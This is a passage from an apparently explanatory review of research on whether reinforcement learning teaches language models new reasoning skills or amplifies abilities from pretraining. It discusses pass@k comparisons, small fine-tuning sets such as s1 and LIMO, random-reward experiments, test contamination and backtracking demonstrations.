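With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to +1.46 and −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. The proof applies only to a model that already reasons soundly some of the time, so it describes amplification and is compatible with Yue and colleagues' account of where the reasoning came from. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO run, CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 training steps. Such a quick gain also looks more like amplification than learning a new skill.

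### Longer training

Another reply is that the trained models in these comparisons had not trained long enough, or on enough kinds of problem. Researchers at NVIDIA tested this with Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which continued for thousands of steps and included logic puzzles as well as mathematics. They reported that the longer training expanded the range of problems a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve.

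In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) re-examined the ProRL models with far more attempts, using 4,096 or 8,192 per maths problem and up to 16,384 per puzzle. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. They compared results question by question because gains on some questions and losses on others can cancel out in the total.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting model | By neither |
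|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| OLMo-2 1B (maths only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

ProRL mostly improved reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time on one attempt and the starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every problem. On a leg-counting puzzle, the trained model scored 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

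The exceptions included an earlier version of the ProRL model, which kept its lead on two puzzle sets, arc_1d and boxnet, and on another graph-colouring task, up to the largest number of attempts compared. Of version 2's 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics. This somewhat supports the idea that reinforcement learning adds more where earlier training has covered less, although most of the losses were outside mathematics too.

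Chance accounts for part of these counts. If two identical models each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, then in a test with 8,192 attempts per model, there is a 23% chance that only the first solves it and a 23% chance that only the second does. Some of the 48 gains may therefore not be real. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL's losses outnumber its gains by more than three to one.

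NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's progress stalled or reversed after thousands of steps, so running the same procedure for longer is unlikely to be enough on its own. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is also a poor guide to pretraining because it had already learned from R1's reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts at each Minerva problem, the base model solved 63.2% of the problems, the supervised fine-tuning version 66.9% and the reinforcement learning version 55.1%. With a single attempt, the reinforcement learning version solved 40.8% and the supervised fine-tuning version 36.0%.

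### How small a probability counts as an ability

Critics say pass@k is meaningless at large k because even random typing would produce a correct proof given unlimited attempts. On the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues reply that the size of the probability matters. Randomly typing a correct 200-token answer from a 30,000-token vocabulary would take about 10⁸⁹⁵ attempts, whereas the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024.

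The page also shows that a model's apparent limit depends on how many attempts it gets. AceReason-Nemotron's developers had reported four AIME problems that their trained model solved and its starting model did not in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model further, it solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. Even after 1,024 straight failures, a model's success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 340 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so "unsolvable" in these studies always means unsolved in a given number of attempts, k.

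Wu and colleagues propose calling a problem accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a stated threshold. Training could then make a solution accessible even if the model already had a small chance of producing it. For deciding whether an ability came from pretraining or fine-tuning, a sensible threshold is the lowest success rate at which a training run could be expected to find correct answers. A run as long as R1-Zero's would have found dozens of correct answers to reinforce at a success rate of one in 100,000, but almost certainly none at one in 10 billion.

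By this standard, an ability counts as present before training even if the base model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. Such a low success rate is of little use to someone who wants an answer, because they would need a reliable checker to pick out the correct attempt.

Random sampling can also underestimate a base model's ability. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) raised Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78% by fixing only the first two tokens of its answers. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

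### Newer runs and other training methods

Studies from 2026 often reproduce the crossing, though sometimes with little data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and calls the crossover "the whole story". The test had 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 is a difference of one problem, from 20 solved to 19. Shen and colleagues likewise found in their chess experiments that pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models while pass@1 rose.

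The training method can affect whether a trained model solves problems that its base model misses over many samples. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning left pass@256 slightly below the base model's on average, but a model trained on problems selected to be near the limit of its ability solved some that the base model had missed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps with a different objective. The resulting model solved every AIME 2025 problem that the base model and a GRPO-trained model had solved, plus three more. The base model gave the new solutions low probability compared with its own wrong answers. This suggests that the solutions were unusual for the base model, but most models give their own text a higher probability than another model's.

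The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school maths problems. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only sharpened the model. Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 in their trillion-parameter model and found that it rose early in training, then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as discovery followed by sharpening. They also call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound", but a plateau in one run cannot establish that.

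The clearest gain comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do, a task far from school mathematics. After 256 attempts per problem, the model with reinforcement learning had solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved, a difference far too uneven to be due to chance. Because the starting model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, the result shows that reinforcement learning extended what that model could do in practice, but it doesn't show what a purely pretrained model lacked.

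### Agents that act over many turns

Reinforcement learning may be able to add more when a model works as an agent, calling tools and reacting to the results. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, reinforcement learning raised the number solved within 64 attempts from 77 to 81. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems lowered it to 73.

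Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands the agent's abilities, but their evidence is weak. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model had solved. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Their analysis also found that training mostly shifted the agent towards strategies that the starting model already used. The maths score stayed at 84 out of 100, but the training contained no mathematics, so this is little evidence about whether training expands abilities.

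*KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with 16, and takes this as evidence that training added abilities the starting model lacked. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that. In the invented example at the start of this section, the trained model reaches 67% with two attempts and the base model only 15% with 16, but the base model overtakes it with more attempts.

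*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the agent study most relevant to self-correction. The trained agents stayed ahead of the starting models on all four main benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. To find out why, the researchers put Qwen3-4B and its trained version in identical situations and scored each model's next action, in a multi-turn programming task and in FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game.

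| Measure | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Situations just after an inserted error where it acted better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks completed after the error, starting model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks completed after the error, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Training made the model better at recovering from mistakes but did not improve its typical action. This recovery is more specific evidence than a rise in the word "wait". But the agent gets feedback from its surroundings, so this is not intrinsic self-correction.

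The starting model gave the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. Over whole successful runs these differences multiplied, and the trained model gave its own run about 10⁹⁹ times the probability that the starting model gave it. This ratio overstates the gap in ability, because it includes every choice of wording and because many other runs would also have succeeded. Still, small differences at each step could let a trained agent outperform the starting model at any practical k, even when each step is fairly likely under the starting model.

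### Scale and the mathematics systems of 2026

Most of these comparisons used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and problems that people had already solved. Tang and colleagues' model is much larger, but they report pass@1024 for only one training run. None of the studies tested the systems that solved long-open mathematical problems in autumn 2026, so the limits found in small models may not apply to those systems. Yue and colleagues say on their project page that they do not rule out a different outcome with larger models and more training data.

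The difference could go in either direction, because a stronger base model has more good reasoning to amplify, but trained agents have outperformed base models in long runs with tools and feedback. A trained model solving an open problem would not settle the question, because the base model might also solve it, very rarely. A direct test would need the same system before and after reinforcement learning, an automatic proof checker to exclude lucky answers, and enough computing power for thousands of very long attempts by the base model.

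## How much fine-tuning it takes to bring the behaviours out

Researchers can train a base model very lightly and see how much it changes, instead of drawing thousands of samples from it. If training that conveys little information leads to long, self-checking solutions, the model could probably produce most of them already. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability must be latent in the pretrained weights, because 1,000 examples are enough to build a competitive reasoning model.

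A behaviour that appears after a little fine-tuning is more likely to have been present already if that training conveyed little information. Even a small dataset can convey a lot. A thousand worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each give the model five million tokens to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong score conveys at most one bit per answer, and a random score conveys nothing about the problem.

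### A thousand worked examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a chain of thought for each. They cut the set to 1,000, mainly by removing questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve and then sampling across 50 subject areas, favouring long chains of thought. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 problems, selected from tens of millions, with solutions written by people and by models such as DeepSeek-R1.

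| Model | Fine-tuning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as tested for s1 | none | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% |
| s1 with "Wait" added | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as tested for LIMO | none | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| LIMO's comparison model, trained on NuminaMath solutions | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |

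The two AIME scores for the untrained model differ by about three problems out of 30. Muennighoff and colleagues took the most likely token at each step, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 random samples.

In the third row, a program stops the model from ending its chain of thought and writes "Wait" instead. In one example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry", continued after the added "Wait" and corrected the count to three. The benefit levelled off after about six additions, and adding the word too often could make the model loop.

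Only 53.6% of s1's 1,000 training examples had correct answers, so the model is unlikely to have gained mainly by learning new mathematics from them. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. But Muennighoff and colleagues report that simpler ways of choosing the 1,000, such as picking at random, lowered the AIME score by around 30 points on average.

LIMO tests what pretraining contributes more directly by fine-tuning the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. That model reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the Qwen2.5 model, but Qwen2.5 had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. However, the comparison measures only accuracy, so the older model may have learned to check its work but lacked the mathematics to benefit from it.

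Neither project shows that the model could check its own work before fine-tuning, because it could have learned to do so from the training examples. Ye and colleagues chose solutions partly for their "extremely frequent verification steps". If each of 1,000 chains of thought contained 20 checks or changes of direction, the model would see 20,000 demonstrations in one pass through the data. Tsui's fine-tuning on about 5,300 reasoning traces has the same limitation.

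The quality of the demonstrations also seems to affect accuracy. When Ye and colleagues trained on 500 problems with solutions of different quality, the best solutions led to an AIME score about 15 points higher than the worst. They graded the solutions on organisation and explanation as well as self-verification, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of self-verification. s1 and LIMO do show that a model with enough mathematical knowledge can learn to reason at length from very few demonstrations.

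### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Reinforcement learning can train a model without demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem in each run. With the best problem, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as with a set of 1,209 problems that included it. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%.

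Another of their problems, which worked almost as well for training, shows how little the model needed to learn. In it, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed, and the model has to find the speed for a given pressure. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The base model usually reached this step without training, and it gave 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 samples. The dataset lists the answer as 12.8, so the training rewarded a less accurate answer than 12.7.

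Training on a single problem still gives a model many scored answers to learn from. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to one problem at every step, or more than 100,000 in the first 100 steps. By then the model almost always earned the reward, yet its test scores kept improving for over 1,000 steps. Eventually its solutions to the training problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

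Words that signal self-reflection became more common on the test problems during training. Nobody had shown the model any reflective solutions at this stage, so the increase is more direct evidence of amplification than s1 or LIMO provides. However, counting these words does not show whether the model repaired more mistakes.

Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain in accuracy, when training on some single problems and on the full dataset, to the model learning to present its answers in the required format. They also trained the model with no reward for correct answers, using only an entropy term, which encourages it to spread its probability over more tokens. MATH-500 accuracy still rose by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 points from training on the best single problem.

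*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology. The effect extends less reliably to other models. Wang and colleagues found gains with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), models outside the Qwen family often did not improve when trained on the sail problem. Shao, Li and colleagues, who ran that study, left out the entropy term and used a problem selected with a Qwen model, which may explain part of the difference.

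### Random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues then removed the information from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on ordinary mathematics problems and changed only the rule for scoring its answers.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
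| Nothing in particular: each answer had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding a wrong answer can be useful if it is close to the right one, because the model may need mostly sound reasoning to reach it. It is harder to explain why random rewards would help. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so without clipping, random rewards raise and lower the probability of any given answer equally on average.

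Clipping upsets this balance by limiting how far a token's probability can move in one round of training, which consists of several updates on the same batch of answers. With a 20% limit, a token that starts at a probability of 0.02 stops responding to rewards once it reaches 0.024, but penalties still affect it. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so rewards always affect it, while penalties stop doing so once its probability falls below 0.68. Over many random updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to write.

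When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance. The first version of their paper offered clipping only as a hypothesis for why random rewards helped, but the revised abstract of February 2026 presents it as the explanation.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its solutions, though it could not run it. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without 28.0%, so making code more common could raise accuracy without teaching the model anything. Simply making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%.

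The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. That model had never written code on these problems, and neither had the base version of OLMo2-7B. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its answers but did better without it. According to Shao and colleagues, random rewards brought the Llama and OLMo models little or no gain because amplifying a common habit helps only if the habit leads to correct answers. Gandhi and colleagues got a Llama model to benefit from reinforcement learning, but only after training it on examples of verification and backtracking.

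Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They derive a limit on its effect and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal, although it makes the model's output less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Some of their starting models had already learned from a stronger model's answers, so those gains are weak evidence about pretraining. They cite an experiment by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made performance worse.

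Whichever explanation is right, random rewards cannot have contained information about which solutions were correct, so any reliable improvement must have come from tendencies the model already had. But Shao and colleagues traced the tendency to write code, and did not show that random rewards bring out backtracking or self-correction.

The accuracy gain from fine-tuning partly reflects a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, with no training. Training with random rewards raised the score from 49.4% to 70.8%, but in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* the model scored 69.0% without that training when given only the question.

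### Memorised test problems

Some of the recovered answers may also have come from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each test problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Completed exactly by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed exactly by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
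| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, even though the truncated text often left out the question. On the two tests that appeared after its release, it completed none of the problems. This is strong evidence that its pretraining data contained many of the older problems, probably with solutions. Random rewards also helped much less on AIME 2025, where Shao and colleagues found that no reward unrelated to correctness added more than 4.5 points.

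For a test that Qwen could not have memorised, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. Because the answers had many decimal places, they gave partial credit for close results:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. Wu and colleagues add a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct answer is 10, an answer of 10.2 gets a reward of 1 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.89. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained with this reward. Training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and performance collapsed when they reversed the reward.

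They conclude that contamination, meaning test problems in the training data, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. But the new test differs from MATH-500 in other ways too. A model may gain little from switching to code on long calculations with decimals, so random rewards could fail there even if Shao and colleagues are right about MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues for the memory explanation, tracing how training with such rewards changes particular layers of the network so that Qwen retrieves memorised answers.

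Contamination makes it hard to use higher scores on MATH-500 as evidence of latent reasoning in Qwen models. If a model recalls an answer from pretraining, that doesn't show where it learned to check its work. The one-problem experiment is affected most, because its headline result is a MATH-500 score. LIMO also improved from 27.3% to 75.4% on problems from China's 2024 high school mathematics league, which the team included to limit contamination. Memorised answers also wouldn't explain why s1 and LIMO write longer solutions with more checking.

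On the arithmetic test, Qwen trained with accurate rewards scored higher than its best result from 16 attempts before training. Wu and colleagues think reinforcement learning helped it apply reliable single-step arithmetic to longer calculations, which would fit the view that training combines existing skills. But the untrained model might have done as well with more than 16 attempts. In the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues now recommend testing several model families and including a run with meaningless rewards as a control.

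### When a little training was not enough

Weaker models can get worse when the reward contains no outside information. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* tested reinforcement learning without correct answers on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the weaker ones often ended up below their starting scores. The smaller models did not write chains of thought long or varied enough for useful self-reflection.

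Google DeepMind found a related problem in a much stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had the model solve problems from MATH, then told it there might be an error and asked for a corrected solution. They used the same prompt whether or not the first solution was right.

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
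|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on the model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs in which both answers are right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Without fine-tuning, the model changed more than three correct answers to wrong ones for each wrong answer it corrected. After fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers, its second attempt scored 1.8 points higher than its first, mainly because it changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. It corrected hardly any more wrong answers than before. When the training data also included pairs of correct answers, the model stopped changing answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

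Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons for these failures. The first is distribution shift. The model learns to correct the mistakes in a fixed dataset, but its own mistakes change as it trains. During fine-tuning it became better at correcting the original model's first attempts and worse at correcting its own. The second is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it with few or no changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also cause this collapse, because a good first answer followed by a copy earns full reward.

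Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages so that the model practises on its own current mistakes:

1. The model earns rewards for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore cannot succeed just by improving its first answer and has to learn to revise.
2. The model earns rewards for both attempts, plus a bonus for progress between them. If the bonus were twice the change in score, turning a wrong answer into a right one would earn 2 extra points, spoiling a right answer would cost 2, and repeating an answer would earn no bonus.

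Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts. Afterwards it rose by about 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6. The model generated all the solutions itself, and the only outside information was whether they were correct. It had also repaired some answers before the training, so the result is compatible with SCoRe having amplified a weak ability. Making that ability useful took a carefully designed reward, whereas s1 needed only imitation of examples. But Muennighoff and colleagues took the examples for s1 from a stronger model that already reasoned at length, an advantage that Kumar and colleagues deliberately gave up with SCoRe.

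Developers have since moved towards rewarding the final result of one long answer. Chen and colleagues credit this kind of reinforcement learning for recent reasoning models such as o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The model can correct itself within its chain of thought, so it needs no second attempt or instruction to look for an error. It still trains on its own mistakes, as in SCoRe, but usually gets no extra reward for correcting them. Many developers also train the model on demonstrations first, through mid-training or supervised fine-tuning.

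Demonstrations can teach a model to announce corrections without making it better at correcting itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added an unrelated concept to models' internal activity while they answered simple questions. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, began to explain probability in terms of body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the subject. It restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and about half of these restarts improved the answer. Telling it to stop whenever it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate to 31.7%, but the restarts were no more likely to improve the answer.

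McKenzie and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but each restart was no more likely to improve the answer than before. More restarts at the same success rate can still rescue more answers in total. The disturbance also continued while the model tried to recover, which makes the task harder than fixing an arithmetic mistake. McKenzie and colleagues tried only one training recipe and do not claim that fine-tuning can never teach a model to monitor itself.

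## Changing the data a model sees before reinforcement learning

Most researchers cannot afford to repeat a whole pretraining run on different data to see whether a behaviour still develops. They usually train a finished base model on a small amount of extra text, or repeat only the last stage of its training, and compare the results.

### Two base models and a number game

Gandhi and colleagues used identical reinforcement learning to train two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. In this game, a player given the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach a target of 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. This requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30 of 250, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished with a score of about 60%, and Llama with about 30%.

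To explain the gap, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' answers. The examples below are invented.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Example with a target of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | checks a result against what the problem requires | "30 + 3 is 33, which is one too many." |
| Backtracking | drops a failed approach and tries another | "Adding won't work, so I'll try multiplying." |
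| Subgoal setting | chooses an intermediate result to aim for | "First I'll try to make 8." |
| Backward chaining | works back from the target to the given numbers | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8." |

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours considerably more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times its size. The larger Llama generally used the behaviours more than the smaller one, but still seldom backtracked. Size alone therefore does not explain why some base models backtrack more than others.

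During training, Qwen's scores rose together with its use of verification and backtracking, while Llama used little of either throughout. Later in the run, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another without them. Counting checking phrases would have missed this later search.

The two models differ in many ways besides these behaviours, so the comparison alone cannot show that the behaviours caused Qwen's gains. The run also included only about 256,000 answers, compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million, so a rare behaviour had much less chance of earning a reward.

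### Teaching Llama the behaviours first

Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama the missing behaviours. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown puzzles and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them, a step they call priming. One set of solutions used only backtracking, three each combined backtracking with one other behaviour, and a fifth used all four behaviours. Further sets served as controls. After priming, they ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

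| What Llama saw before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | about 30% |
| Solutions that showed the behaviours | substantial gains, up to Qwen's level or above |
| Only wrong solutions, showing all four behaviours | the same as with correct solutions |
| Empty chains of thought | about 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens, as long as real solutions | about 30–35% |

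The placeholder result rules out answer length as the explanation. Training on empty chains of thought even harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours, so a thousand examples can suppress these behaviours as well as teach them.

After priming with examples of all four behaviours, the models backtracked and verified more as reinforcement learning went on, but used subgoals and backward chaining less. When the examples paired backtracking with only subgoals or only backward chaining, the models kept using that second behaviour.

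It is easy to read too much into the success of the wrong solutions, because a failed Countdown attempt can still contain correct arithmetic and a sensible search, and fail only to reach the target. Every set that showed any behaviours included backtracking, so the experiment cannot show whether verification alone would have been enough.

### How much backtracking to show

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), Cai, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of backtracking in the fine-tuning data. They generated solutions with a search program instead of a language model, so they could set how many wrong turns each solution took before it succeeded. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The best number of wrong turns differed between three puzzles, one of which was Arc 1D, where the model has to work out the rule that transforms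 a row of cells.

| Puzzle | Accuracy before any training | Best number of backtracks | Final accuracy with that number | Final accuracy with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 1 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 5 | 28.9% | 14.4% |

When Cai and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Sudoku without demonstrations, the reward stayed at 0.1, which is the bonus for putting an answer in the right format. The model therefore had virtually no correct solutions to learn from.

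They conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the examples. Three puzzles are limited evidence for this, and the Sudoku results do not improve steadily with more backtracks. Training broke down with one backtrack and with ten, although the model reached 14.4% with none. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment is better evidence about how to design fine-tuning data than about pretraining.

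Two of their other experiments qualify the results from Llama. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on its own short solutions, which rarely contained words such as "wait". This improved on reinforcement learning alone in six of eight puzzles. The exceptions were Countdown and Sudoku, where systematic search helps. Gandhi and colleagues may therefore have found such a large effect partly because they chose Countdown.

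In the second, Cai and colleagues paired each puzzle with the solution to a different one. The text still contained backtracking, but the model scored 0% on all three puzzles after reinforcement learning. Solutions with wrong answers had worked nearly as well as correct ones, so the examples apparently can have wrong answers, but they do have to address the question.

The source of the examples may matter too. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 200,000 solutions from one of two sources. They assembled one set by prompting models to carry out one step at a time, such as splitting up the problem or reflecting on the work so far. The other set came from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Reinforcement learning then added 4.2 points on MATH-500 for the model trained on assembled solutions and 5.3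 for the one trained on QwQ's. On TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems, it added nothing for the former and 3.4 points for the latter. The assembled solutions were less useful even though they had reflection steps in the right places, but QwQ's solutions may also have contained better mathematics.

Too much branching in the training data can also hurt performance. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that removing the fine-tuning traces that changed direction most often improved results across benchmarks. Models trained on the full set tended to get stuck in redundant exploration.

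### From puzzle solutions to web pages

Training on solutions to Countdown puzzles teaches a model the game as well as the behaviours, so Gandhi and colleagues turned to OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages used in pretraining. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to examine 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, a similar collection, and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent.

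A large corpus can contain many examples of backtracking even if backtracking is rare. At a hypothetical rate of one document in 1,000, a corpus of ten million documents would contain 10,000 examples.

Next, the researchers sorted OpenWebMath documents into a set that showed the behaviours and a control set that showed hardly any. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a first-person train of thought and an answer, giving 8.3 million tokens per set. They continued Llama's next-token training on one set or the other and then applied reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama performed about as well as Qwen when trained on the first set, but improved only a little when trained on the control set. Both sets had the same format and amount of text, so the behaviours are the most likely cause of the difference.

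This is the closest that Gandhi and colleagues come to changing pretraining itself, but they did not train on raw web text. For the first set, they told Qwen-2.5-32B to make sure that the rewritten thoughts contained the behaviours. Llama therefore learned from passages written by a larger Qwen model, and the amount of text was closer to a fine-tuning set than to a pretraining corpus. The experiment shows that data added before reinforcement learning can determine how much a model gains from that training. It does not show whether ordinary web pages contain enough backtracking to have the same effect.

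### Looking for the behaviours in pretraining text

Yeo and colleagues searched for such pages after their own training run. They applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 52.0% to 77.4%. They tracked how often the model used "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however", and saw no substantial increase in the words that most clearly signal reflection. The base model already wrote "recheck" sometimes, so they suspected that it had learned to revisit solutions during pretraining.

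The researchers used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find web pages that describe self-correction explicitly. On one, a student solving x + 7 = 10 hurriedly writes x = 2. Substituting 2 into the equation gives 9, so the student knows to go back and find another solution. Another page teaches children to solve 78 − 57 in as many ways as they can.

Yeo and colleagues then searched OpenWebMath itself. They used GPT-4o to generate typical phrases, such as "Wait, does that check out?", and the MinHash algorithm to find documents with similar wording. Many of the matches were forum threads in which several people discussed a problem. They suggest that long chains of thought may originate in human dialogue. They also point out that forums are a common source in OpenWebMath, so a search would probably turn up forum threads anyway. They do not report how many matches they found or how many came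 from other kinds of page.

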